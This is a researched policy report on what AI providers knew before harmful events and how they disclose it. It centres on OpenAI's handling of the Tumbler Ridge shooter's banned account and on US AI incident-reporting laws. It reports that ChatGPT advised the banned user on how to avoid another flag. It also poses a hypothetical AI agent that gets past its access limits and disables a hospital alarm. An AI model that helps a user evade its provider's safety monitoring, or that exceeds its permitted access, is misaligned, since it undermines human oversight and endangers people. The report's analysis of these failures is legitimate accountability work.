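# What AI providers knew: disclosing warning signs after a harmful event

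## What counts as a signal, and what is disclosure after the event?

Retrospective disclosure means telling someone outside a company, after a harmful event, what warning signs the company had beforehand and what it did about them. People tell AI chatbots about their quarrels, plans and despair, and the companies that run the chatbots keep those conversations and search them for signs of danger. After a shooting or a suicide, it sometimes turns out that a company had an alarming conversation on file, had already closed the person's account, or had seen its own chatbot fail a safety test. For example, O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed in a letter to a Canadian minister that OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, months before the shooting, and had not referred it to the police.

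The *provider* is the company that runs an AI service and holds its records, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A *pre-incident signal* is information the provider held before a harmful event that bore on the chance of that event, even if nobody had looked at it. A signal can make the event seem less likely as well as more likely. If a user wrote something frightening on Monday and explained on Tuesday that it was a scene for a novel, both messages are signals, and a provider that discloses only Monday's message misleads its audience. A signal can also be weak. Most people who write alarming things to a chatbot harm nobody, so the base rate of violence (how common it is in the whole group, before anyone considers a signal) is low, and even a vivid message may raise the odds only a little.

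Because the definition refers to an event, no one can identify the signals with certainty until the event has happened. Before then, the provider has many worrying conversations and no sure way to tell which of them is connected to a future attack. Anyone who looks for the signals afterwards already knows the outcome, which tends to make the event seem more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A related error, outcome bias, is judging a decision by its result rather than by what was known when it was made.

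### From conversation to police referral

A signal about a user begins as ordinary data. The user types a message, the provider's computers generate a reply, and the provider stores both along with account details. How long the provider keeps this data depends on its retention rules and often on the user's settings.

There are too many conversations for staff to read, so software goes through them first. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI posted in April 2026, describes the company's process in detail. OpenAI uses classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a category such as threats. It also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When one of these tools finds something, it places a *flag*, which marks a conversation or account for possible rule-breaking or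 danger. A person can place a flag too, and reports from other users can start a review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. A single message may look harmless even when a series of conversations suggests something worse, so a provider can hold all the pieces of a signal without any one of them setting off a flag.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer may dismiss the flag as low risk, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI bans the account, closes the person's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. Most cases end there, and nobody besides the company and the user hears of them.

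OpenAI escalates a limited subset of cases to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against "structured criteria" that the company does not set out in the post. Outside experts in mental health and behaviour advise on difficult cases. At this point someone applies the *referral threshold*, a provider's test for reporting a user to the police. OpenAI's test is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and a user can meet it without specifying the target, means and timing. In February 2026 O'Leary described this flexibility as a recent change, so judging an older decision requires knowing which version of the threshold was in force at the time.

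OpenAI handled suicide risk differently from threats to others. *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier OpenAI post, describes a small review team that could ban users who were planning to harm others, and says the company could refer cases to the police if the threat was imminent. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. The reason nobody called the police may therefore be different after a suicide than after a shooting.

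Less of Anthropic's process is public. Its Safeguards team combines policy, enforcement, data-science, engineering and threat-intelligence staff, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. Anthropic generally refuses to disclose user information, but makes an exception when it believes an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how this works in practice. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the arrest of a Florida woman over an alleged threat against a sheriff's office. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company went to the police. The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. About six weeks earlier, a San Francisco user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's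 chief executive on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the police at nine on the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had neither arrested nor charged him.

Brinsa does not object to either referral. He complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, or against what threshold. Those would have been the facts that mattered if the San Francisco threat had been real and the attack had come on the Monday. A gap of almost four days might mean careful checking or a flag left in a queue over a weekend.

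AI companies also ban far more accounts than they refer to police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Those bans cover breaches of any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves. The company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The figures come from different companies and different months, so they can't be used to calculate a referral rate. A ban falls well short of a finding that someone is dangerous, so a headline that a company "had already banned" an attacker doesn't show that the company had judged them dangerous.

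### Five senses of "the company knew"

In an invented case, a warehouse worker loses his job in March and spends four evenings writing to a chatbot about his former supervisor. On the fourth evening, a classifier flags the conversation. A reviewer reads it the next morning, bans the account, and writes in the case note that the man may be dangerous. The note goes to a manager with the authority to call the police, who decides it falls short of the referral threshold. In June the man attacks the supervisor, and a reporter asks the company whether it knew.

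- The provider stored the data. This was true from the first evening. Had the matter rested there, nobody at the company would have had any idea of the danger, and "knew" would mean only that someone could have found the conversation by looking for it.
- A system flagged it. This was true from the fourth evening. If no one had opened the flag before June, the company's failing would lie in its staffing or in how it ranked its queue.
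- A person read it. This happened on the fifth day. A different reader might have taken the messages for angry venting and closed the case, and then an employee would have known the words without believing in the danger.
- Staff judged it dangerous. The case note records that belief, and its date.
- A decision-maker declined to act. The manager had the judgement in front of her and chose not to call the police. Now there is a reason to examine, and an investigator can hold it up against the threshold.

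A spokesman who takes "knew" to mean "decided that the threat was real and imminent" can honestly tell the reporter that the company did not know. The supervisor's lawyer can honestly say that it knew from the first evening, if he takes the word to mean "had it on file." Each has an interest in the sense he chose, which is a good reason to distrust the word when it is left undefined. Each sense also requires different evidence. Server logs show that the material was stored, a timestamp shows that it was flagged, and a record of who opened the file shows that someone read it. There may be no record of what the manager thought unless she wrote it down.

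Real cases are messier than this one. A report from another user can bring a reviewer to a conversation that no classifier flagged. The manager declined the referral, but she did act in a sense, because the company banned the account. A description of the case should therefore specify which action someone refused. A company can also have data that it hasn't yet connected to a person. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI learned of a second account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker only after the attacker's name became public.

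### Signals about a user, signals about the system

Signals can also concern the provider's product rather than one person, such as a worrying test result before release, a cluster of complaints, or a safeguard that fails under certain conditions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade in longer interactions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. If someone who had talked to ChatGPT for months then died by suicide, that knowledge would be a pre-incident signal even if the company had never flagged the user. Providers sometimes act on such concerns before any harm occurs. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026).

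The five senses also apply here, with small changes. A test result can sit unread in a database, an automated check can mark it as a failure, a researcher can read it, a team can judge it serious, and an executive can release the model anyway. But a fault in the system affects every user at once, and there is no individual to report to the police, so the provider's options are to repair the model, hold it back or warn its users. Privacy is less of an obstacle to disclosure because a test result need not contain anyone's conversations, but a detailed account of how a safeguard fails may help people defeat it. Cause is also harder to establish. Even if a safeguard is known to weaken in long conversations, someone has to read the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages to find out whether it weakened in the conversation in question.

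### What retrospective disclosure is not

A *duty to warn* is a legal duty to alert a possible victim or the police before harm happens. Its best-known source is *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California case about a psychotherapist's patient. Police referrals have the same purpose, whether or not a law requires them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another preventive measure, an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative for the company to notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. These measures are all meant to prevent a harmful event, while retrospective disclosure comes afterwards and serves to explain what happened, hold people to account and perhaps prevent the next one. The two purposes can overlap in the first hours after an attack, when the same records may show the police that an accomplice is still at large.

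An *incident report* is a notice to a regulator that a defined kind of harm or failure has occurred. A company can file one that gives the date and nature of the harm without disclosing what its staff had seen beforehand. Some reporting schemes also cover the *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A near miss can leave the same flags and case notes as a disaster, but there is no bereaved family to ask for them.

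Evidence in a lawsuit reaches outsiders because one side forces the other to produce it. But somebody has to sue first, only records relevant to the claim emerge, and a settlement can end the process before the public sees any of them. The police can also compel disclosure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content, 620 for non-content data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Those totals do not separate requests that followed an attack from others. When disclosure is compelled, the company responds to a specific request, so a signal that nobody thought to ask about can remain undisclosed.

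An *internal review* is a company's written account of what went wrong. It counts as retrospective disclosure only when someone outside the company receives it. A *duty of candour* is a duty to tell those harmed, openly and promptly, what went wrong, so a provider under this duty could not wait for the family to find a lawyer.

### Who needs to know

The police usually need the records first. They have to work out what the attacker intended and whether anyone else is in danger, so they want the conversations themselves, and quickly.

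Bereaved families want to know how a relative died and whether anyone could have prevented it. They need the record of that particular case, including the chatbot's replies, and someone to explain what a flag or a ban meant in it. Statistics don't help them with this. The record may also help them decide whether to sue. OpenAI publishes totals for government requests and for child-safety reports, but no separate figure for families or coroners.

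A coroner investigates certain deaths and may hold an *inquest*, a public inquiry into how someone died that does not decide civil or criminal liability. The coroner needs evidence that links the conversations to the death, and that evidence must be preserved until the hearing. In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom can issue a *data preservation notice* ordering a service to keep a dead child's data for this purpose.

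Regulators want to know whether the provider obeyed the law and followed its own policy, and whether the same fault contributed to several cases. They therefore need thresholds, staffing levels and test results more than they need any one conversation.

The public has the weakest claim to see the conversations, but a strong claim to know whether the service is safe and whether the rules governing it work. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It is to contain anonymised examples and supporting data. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans, so the company can choose what the public learns.

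### The four questions for any rule

Any rule on retrospective disclosure has to settle what the provider must disclose, to whom, when, and with what protection.

A rule that only required disclosure of "what the provider knew" would encourage the provider to answer in the narrowest of the five senses of "knew". A stricter rule could require the date of each step from storage to decision, the referral threshold in force at the time, and any relevant fault in the system. It would also have to specify whether the provider must disclose the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. Rijo reports that in a Brazilian case that began with a referral by OpenAI, the defendant's lawyer argues that the company gave investigators only his client's queries, not ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out one side of a conversation can make a user look worse, or a chatbot look better, than the full conversation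 would.

Disclosure may involve giving different information to different recipients. A coroner may need a transcript that no newspaper should print, and a regulator may need test results that would mean little to a family.

The timing of disclosure involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A company that speaks within days may still be finding relevant accounts, as OpenAI was after Tumbler Ridge. But waiting for a half-yearly report can delay disclosure by months. An attack in July 2026 would fall in the period covered by the report OpenAI has promised for early 2027.

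*Protection* covers the privacy of the user and everyone the user wrote about, as well as the provider's staff. A *just culture* punishes gross negligence and wilful violations but not honest mistakes. *Confidential reporting* lets people report errors and near misses to a trusted body that conceals their identities. Without protections like these, a reviewer who expects a lawyer to read her case notes aloud in court may write vaguer notes or stop writing them.

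## What did OpenAI know before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user, had staff review her account and banned it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at her home and six at a school. These facts are undisputed. Other parts of the story come from reporters' unnamed sources or from plaintiffs' allegations in lawsuits. OpenAI denies some of those allegations.

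### The flag, the review and the ban

O'Leary described OpenAI's review of the account in a letter of February 26, 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system first detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI found a breach and banned the account. O'Leary wrote that, based on "what we could see at that time", the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a police referral.

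*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the systems that caught the account scan for misuse, including the possible furthering of violent activities. Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker gravely injured, allege in a lawsuit that the system flagged the account more specifically for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If they are right, that label and a finding of no credible and imminent planning could both be accurate, although the label will look damning beside the finding. A classifier works from the text, and a reviewer then has to judge whether there is a real plan and whether it is close. But a reviewer who departed from a label like that should have had a reason, and OpenAI's letter does not give one.

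The exact wording of the threshold also matters, and accounts of it differ. O'Leary used "planning" for the 2025 decision and "risk" for the company's newer criteria, and a test of risk can cover a user who never mentions a plan. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* gives the 2025 wording as "credible or imminent planning", where the letter has "and". The version with "or" would be much easier to meet, since either condition would be enough.

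The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the internal debate, said that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, as relayed in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting Canadian authorities but concluded that the activity fell short of the threshold, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. It is much less clear who made that decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the employees "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities. Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, reports that staff debated and company leaders decided, and that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events. O'Leary's letter mentions neither a debate nor a leader. If the employees themselves decided against calling the police,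 they probably applied a strict threshold, but if managers overruled employees who wanted to call, the problem may lie in who had the authority to decide.

Global News notes that Canada's privacy legislation did not require private companies to report illegal or troubling behaviour to the police, so OpenAI was applying its own reporting rule.

The Gebala family also claims that OpenAI's leaders handled the account with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence", according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that shortly after a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, it identified an account associated with the gunman and passed information to law enforcement. This was about two months before the Tumbler Ridge account was flagged. OpenAI could infer little about any particular user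 from one earlier attacker, since the service has hundreds of millions of users by O'Leary's figure. But the earlier case makes it harder to argue that nobody at the company could have imagined a ChatGPT user carrying out a shooting.

### The second account

After the ban, the user opened another account. OpenAI had a system for finding people who return after a ban for violent activity, but it did not detect her. According to O'Leary, OpenAI found the account after the attacker's name became public and shared it with the police. O'Leary's letter does not give the date the user opened the account.

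Information about the user's ChatGPT conversations comes mainly from Mark Follman, the national affairs editor of Mother Jones, who says he reviewed "significant portions" of her chat history and spoke to several people with knowledge of the matter. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) relates his main findings. The user told the chatbot on her second account what had happened to her first. The chatbot explained the flag and advised her on how to avoid another. It sometimes pushed back or refused requests, but the conversations continued until the day of the attack.

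If this is accurate, OpenAI's servers held a user's statement that the company had already banned her. The statement may have gone unread. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had flagged the second account and, if so, what anyone had done about it. He says the company declined to answer any of his questions.

According to Bond, OpenAI says it was not aware of the second account until after the shooting. "Aware" is as ambiguous as "knew". The statement could be true if no system had ever flagged the account, if a system had flagged it but nobody had opened the flag, or if a reviewer had read the conversations without connecting them to the banned user. It is established that a system flagged the first account, that people reviewed it and that the company decided against a referral. For the second account, the only established step before the attack is that OpenAI stored the data.

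Banning the first account may also have made the second harder to judge. OpenAI's reviewers normally consider a user's earlier behaviour, but unless the company linked the two accounts, a reviewer looking at the second would not have seen what the user did on the first. A referral to police in June would at least have given officers a name or address to start from, if OpenAI had either.

### The first ten days after the attack

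On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and a staff member before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to Bond.

OpenAI officials met a representative of the British Columbia government the next day. The office of the province's premier, David Eby, later told reporters that the meeting had been arranged earlier to discuss opening a Canadian office. Global News does not report whether anyone at OpenAI had by then connected the attacker with the banned account. OpenAI would have more to explain if it had made the connection and still discussed office space than if it had not yet searched its records.

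OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, which was investigating the shooting. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed on February 21 that the company had "reached out to the RCMP after the incident". This counts as a voluntary disclosure because OpenAI initiated the contact. Clark did not say when the contact took place, so the police may have been without the records for up to eleven days.

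The public learned of the suspect's account from the Journal. By the evening of February 20 in Canada, ten days after the attack, OpenAI had confirmed to the press that it had detected and banned the account the previous June and had not referred her to the police. There can be good reasons to tell detectives something before telling the press, because publicity can influence witnesses. But OpenAI confirmed the story publicly only after a newspaper had discovered it, and nothing shows when or whether the company would have volunteered it.

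### The letter to the minister

Solomon summoned senior OpenAI staff to Ottawa, where they met him and three other ministers on Tuesday, February 24. Chan Park, the company's head of policy, came with six colleagues. Solomon told reporters that the ministers left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. O'Leary's letter followed that Thursday.

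Much of the letter consists of promises that ministers had pressed for. OpenAI said it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, refer distressed users to local services, get better at catching banned users who come back, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems detect possible violence. The letter also contained two facts that mattered more than the promises. One was the second account, which BetaKit counted among the letter's revelations. OpenAI wrote the letter under pressure, but it could have left out this failure of its own detection system, and it deserves some credit for disclosing it.

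The other was a statement that under its "enhanced" protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it now. OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on its new, more flexible criteria. The statement is narrower than an admission of error, since a company can follow its old rule correctly and later decide that the rule was too strict. O'Leary also knew the outcome when she wrote, and whether the decision was reasonable in June 2025 is a separate question.

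The timing of the change is more awkward for the company. O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the shooting that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", so at least some of the work on the new criteria came before the shooting. For part of the autumn or winter, OpenAI may have had both a threshold that the June conversations would have met and a record of the banned account. Her letter gives no indication that anyone reviewed old cases when the criteria changed. However, OpenAI could have loosened the criteria again after February 10, and the version that would catch the June account might be the later one. The date of the change would settle this, but Global News asked OpenAI for it more than once and did not get an answer.

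Eby called the promises "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge" and asked for a national reporting threshold, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own".

### The request to re-examine a year of flags

On March 4, 2026, Solomon spoke by video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked him to apply the new standards to old cases, a step the letter had left out. OpenAI would review accounts it had previously flagged and report any that met the new threshold to the RCMP. The request covered everything the company had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). That period would include the month of the Tumbler Ridge ban.

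Solomon said that Altman had agreed to the request and had told him the reassessment was already under way. A company spokesperson described the call in general terms and did not specifically confirm a retroactive review, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI would not comment on the request when Osman's publication, The Logic, asked. It is established that the minister made the request, but the claim that OpenAI accepted it rests on his account.

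A published count of the Canadian accounts that met the new threshold but not the old one would help people judge both thresholds. If the review found three, the June case would look like a rare case that fell just short of the old threshold, and police could have followed up all three in a week. If it found three thousand, the old threshold was filtering out many users, nearly all of whom never attacked anyone, and police would have had trouble telling which ones posed a threat.

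The figures OpenAI has published since then do not show the outcome of the re-examination. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced that it made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but did not break them down by place or outcome or give a figure for any earlier quarter. The referrals may or may not include old Canadian cases. The promised Community Safety Report will start with the second half of 2026. If staff did the re-examination in the spring, when Solomon said it had begun, the report will not cover it unless OpenAI chooses to include earlier work.

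On the same call, OpenAI also agreed to give Solomon a report on its systems for identifying high-risk offenders and people who repeatedly break its rules. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, to examine the report and advise his office. This would let someone outside the company see how the detection works, but it would not by itself explain why OpenAI made its June 2025 decision.

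### The apology

In late April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter published by a local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police about the account it banned the previous June, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

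Those words concern the first account, for which OpenAI had considered a referral and decided against it. An apology for the second account would have been for failing to notice that a banned user had returned. The spokesperson declined to comment beyond the letter.

### Who overruled whom?

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On September 2, people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints in a San Francisco federal court. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team reviewed the conversations, judged that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended telling the RCMP. They say the company's global affairs team overruled that recommendation in June 2025. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads the global affairs team, which handles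 public relations, public policy and political relationships.

The plaintiffs are less certain about who made the decision. Deidre Rushlow, a teacher at the school, alleges in her complaint that the decision came, "on information and belief", from Lehane, who is not a defendant, or someone in his chain of command, and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for something their client believes but does not know first-hand, so the allegation should not be read as testimony. They commonly use it to plead facts that only the defendant's records can prove.

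OpenAI disputes the allegation. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him "in any way". Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations factors were involved.

Kwon firmly denies Lehane's part in the decision and the alleged motive. In the remarks Bond quotes, he neither denies that investigators recommended a referral nor names the person who made the final decision. With dozens of lawsuits pending, he may have had reasons for not addressing those points. But even if his whole statement is true, the safety staff could have wanted to call the police and someone other than Lehane could have refused. British Columbia makes a version of the claim that does not depend on Lehane's involvement.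 In its own lawsuit, announced on September 21, the province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that company leadership rejected the advice, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except the people who profit from them. He worked there the year before the decision, so his remark is about how such systems are overseen in general and isn't evidence of what happened in this case.

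### The refusal and the leak

When British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the province's lawsuit at a news conference, she also disclosed that OpenAI had refused her government's request for the attacker's conversations. OpenAI had not given them to the federal government in February either. In its short reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI mentioned working with government and law enforcement but, as Weichel quotes it, did not address the refusal. The company can have legitimate reasons to treat a government that is suing it differently from the police. But by September, ministers, families and the public were arguing about conversations few of them had seen.

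Human review is the normal next step when OpenAI's software flags an account, and reviewers dismiss some of what they see. Sharma therefore read too much into the review when telling reporters that the conversation was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review by OpenAI employees". The ban is better evidence of alarm, and the reported argument over calling the police is stronger evidence than the ban.

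Follman's investigation appeared three days later, on September 24, and was the first public description of what the two accounts contained. Sharma said she was shocked by it, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The Tyee, a Canadian news site, republished the investigation in November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026).

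The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) pointed out that his report does not disclose its sources. He read long stretches of the record, which makes him a much better witness than a reporter working from a summary, but someone may have chosen which portions he saw. The passages he describes should count as reported rather than established until other people can read them in context. That may happen soon, because on December 5 The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the communications made public.

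The table lists the disclosures in order. "By choice" means that OpenAI approached the recipient without a known demand for that information.

| Date | Fact | Who revealed it | To whom | By choice or under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After February 10, 2026; exact date not public | OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the attacker | OpenAI | RCMP | By choice |
| February 20–21 | The flag, the ban and the absence of a referral | The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI | The public | Under pressure from the press |
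| February 21 | OpenAI had considered alerting the police | OpenAI, by email | The press | Under pressure from the press |
| After the attacker's name became public | The second account | OpenAI | Police | By choice |
| February 26 | The second account; OpenAI would now refer the first | O'Leary | Federal ministers | Under pressure from ministers, though OpenAI chose to include the second account |
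| March 4–5 | OpenAI had agreed to re-examine flagged cases (the minister's account) | Solomon | The public | OpenAI did not confirm it |
| Late April | Apology for not alerting police to the first account | Altman | Residents of Tumbler Ridge | By choice, after months of criticism |
| September 2 | Global affairs staff overruled advice to call the police (alleged; OpenAI disputes it) | Plaintiffs | A US court | Against OpenAI's denial |
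| September 21 | OpenAI had refused to give British Columbia the conversations | Sharma | The press | Revealed by the government OpenAI refused |
| September 24; republished November 3 | Contents of both accounts (reported) | Follman | The public | OpenAI declined to answer his questions |

OpenAI was most forthcoming with the police, giving them both accounts without, as far as is known, being asked. It gave federal ministers an outline after they summoned the company, and it refused the province's request. None of the disclosures in the table went specifically to the bereaved families, though they could read Altman's letter in the local paper. Several of the families went to court.

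### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has said it did not call the police because it did not identify credible and imminent planning, but it has not explained how it reached that conclusion. Reviewers might have taken the conversations for fiction, or believed the threat but thought it distant. They might not have known who the user was or where she lived. They may also have considered her privacy. O'Leary's letter mentions protecting users' privacy in general terms, without specifying whether it was a factor in this case. There is a serious argument that it should be. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, so knowing which is true matters for more than assigning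 blame.

The release of the conversations will not settle what OpenAI knew, because transcripts record only what the user and the chatbot wrote. Any record of the reviewers' reasoning would be in case notes, emails and messages between staff. Those may emerge in the lawsuits, unless the court grants OpenAI's request to dismiss dozens of the claims in favour of a trial in British Columbia. A coroner's inquest in the province may also address some of the same questions.

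The name of the person who decided is also missing. O'Leary's letter attributes the finding about the threshold only to "we", and Kwon has ruled out one executive. Even a job title would show whether the company's specialists made the decision or only advised an executive outside the safety teams. If the head of investigations had the final say, the specialists either got it wrong or had too strict a rule to work with.

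OpenAI also hasn't revealed how many accounts resembled this one. Whether over 200 referrals in a quarter is a lot depends on how many accounts reviewers considered, and Rijo noted that the company gave no baseline. The figure also comes from a year after the June decision, when the threshold was looser. To put that decision in context, OpenAI would need to publish how many accounts it flagged for violence in the second quarter of 2025, how many of those a person read, how many it banned and how many it referred. Reviewers could easily have called the police about five cases like this one that month, but if there were five thousand, they needed some way of choosing, and the public would want to know how they chose.

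## What do AI providers report after an incident, by law and by choice?

California already had a law on AI incident reports when the Tumbler Ridge attack took place in February 2026. On the known facts, the law did not require OpenAI to report anything, and even a company that must file a report need not mention what it noticed before the harm. New York and Illinois completed similar laws later in 2026. The European Union's rules go further, and a voluntary European code comes closest to requiring companies to disclose earlier warning signs. Some of the most informative disclosures so far have come from a provider that was not required to publish them.

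### Three American laws with nearly the same form

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a customer's computers with little supervision. In April, an agent at an insurance firm gets past its access limits, and an engineer shuts it down before it does any damage. She writes up the episode, and her manager decides to keep selling the product. In June, an agent running on the same model gets past its limits in the same way at a hospital and switches off an alarm system, and a patient dies. The April episode was a near miss, and the June incident also makes it a pre-incident signal.

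The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a "frontier developer" to report any "critical safety incident" involving its most powerful models. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law therefore does not cover a small firm that runs a companion app on another company's model, even if that firm holds all the conversations.

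The hospital death would probably qualify as a critical safety incident, because the term includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The company would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report would cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's own internal use of a model. The company could truthfully report all of this without mentioning April.

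The company could also leave out what happened in April even if the engineer's note turned up in August, after the first report. A company that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it could let the original stand. California does forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company wrote that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour, the note might get it into trouble, so saying nothing about April would be much safer.

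California's legislators could have required a second, fuller report once a company had investigated, but they didn't. There is a case for keeping the initial form short, because they wanted early notice of "ongoing and emerging risks". A company can describe what happened long before it can establish which employees knew what. If it had only 15 days to reconstruct what it knew, it might get the history wrong or let its lawyers write something too vague to be useful.

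The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions and four reporting fields. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies send reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also copies the definitions. In Illinois, companies report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and have to supply only the date, the reasons and the short statement. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that this law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

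New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days, but when the clock starts is the more interesting difference. In Illinois it starts when the company learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test, or the point when the company determines that there was an incident. Suppose the hospital phones on a Monday with logs that show the agent switching off the alarm, and the company's lawyers take three weeks to agree that this was a loss of control. In California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only after those three weeks. In New York and Illinois the 72 hours would probably run from Monday. To enforce that limit, a regulator has to find out what the company knew and when, but only from June onwards, so what the engineer wrote in April doesn't affect the deadline.

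Two provisions could indirectly reveal what happened in April. New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, so it could add a question about earlier signs without new legislation. In Illinois, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor who asked to see the file on the hospital might well find the engineer's note. But the audit covers compliance in general, and a patient's death does not oblige anyone to commission one.

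Outsiders will see very little of these incident reports. All three states exempt them from public-records laws, so the patient's family could not obtain the company's report through a records request. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, and they will publish annual summaries of anonymised and aggregated information, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the agencies only have to review those from developers. New York and Illinois also state that their laws give nobody a private right to sue over a violation.

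### Would the Tumbler Ridge shooting have counted?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about six weeks before the shooting. Its definition of a critical safety incident has no geographical limit, so the attack's location alone would not have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

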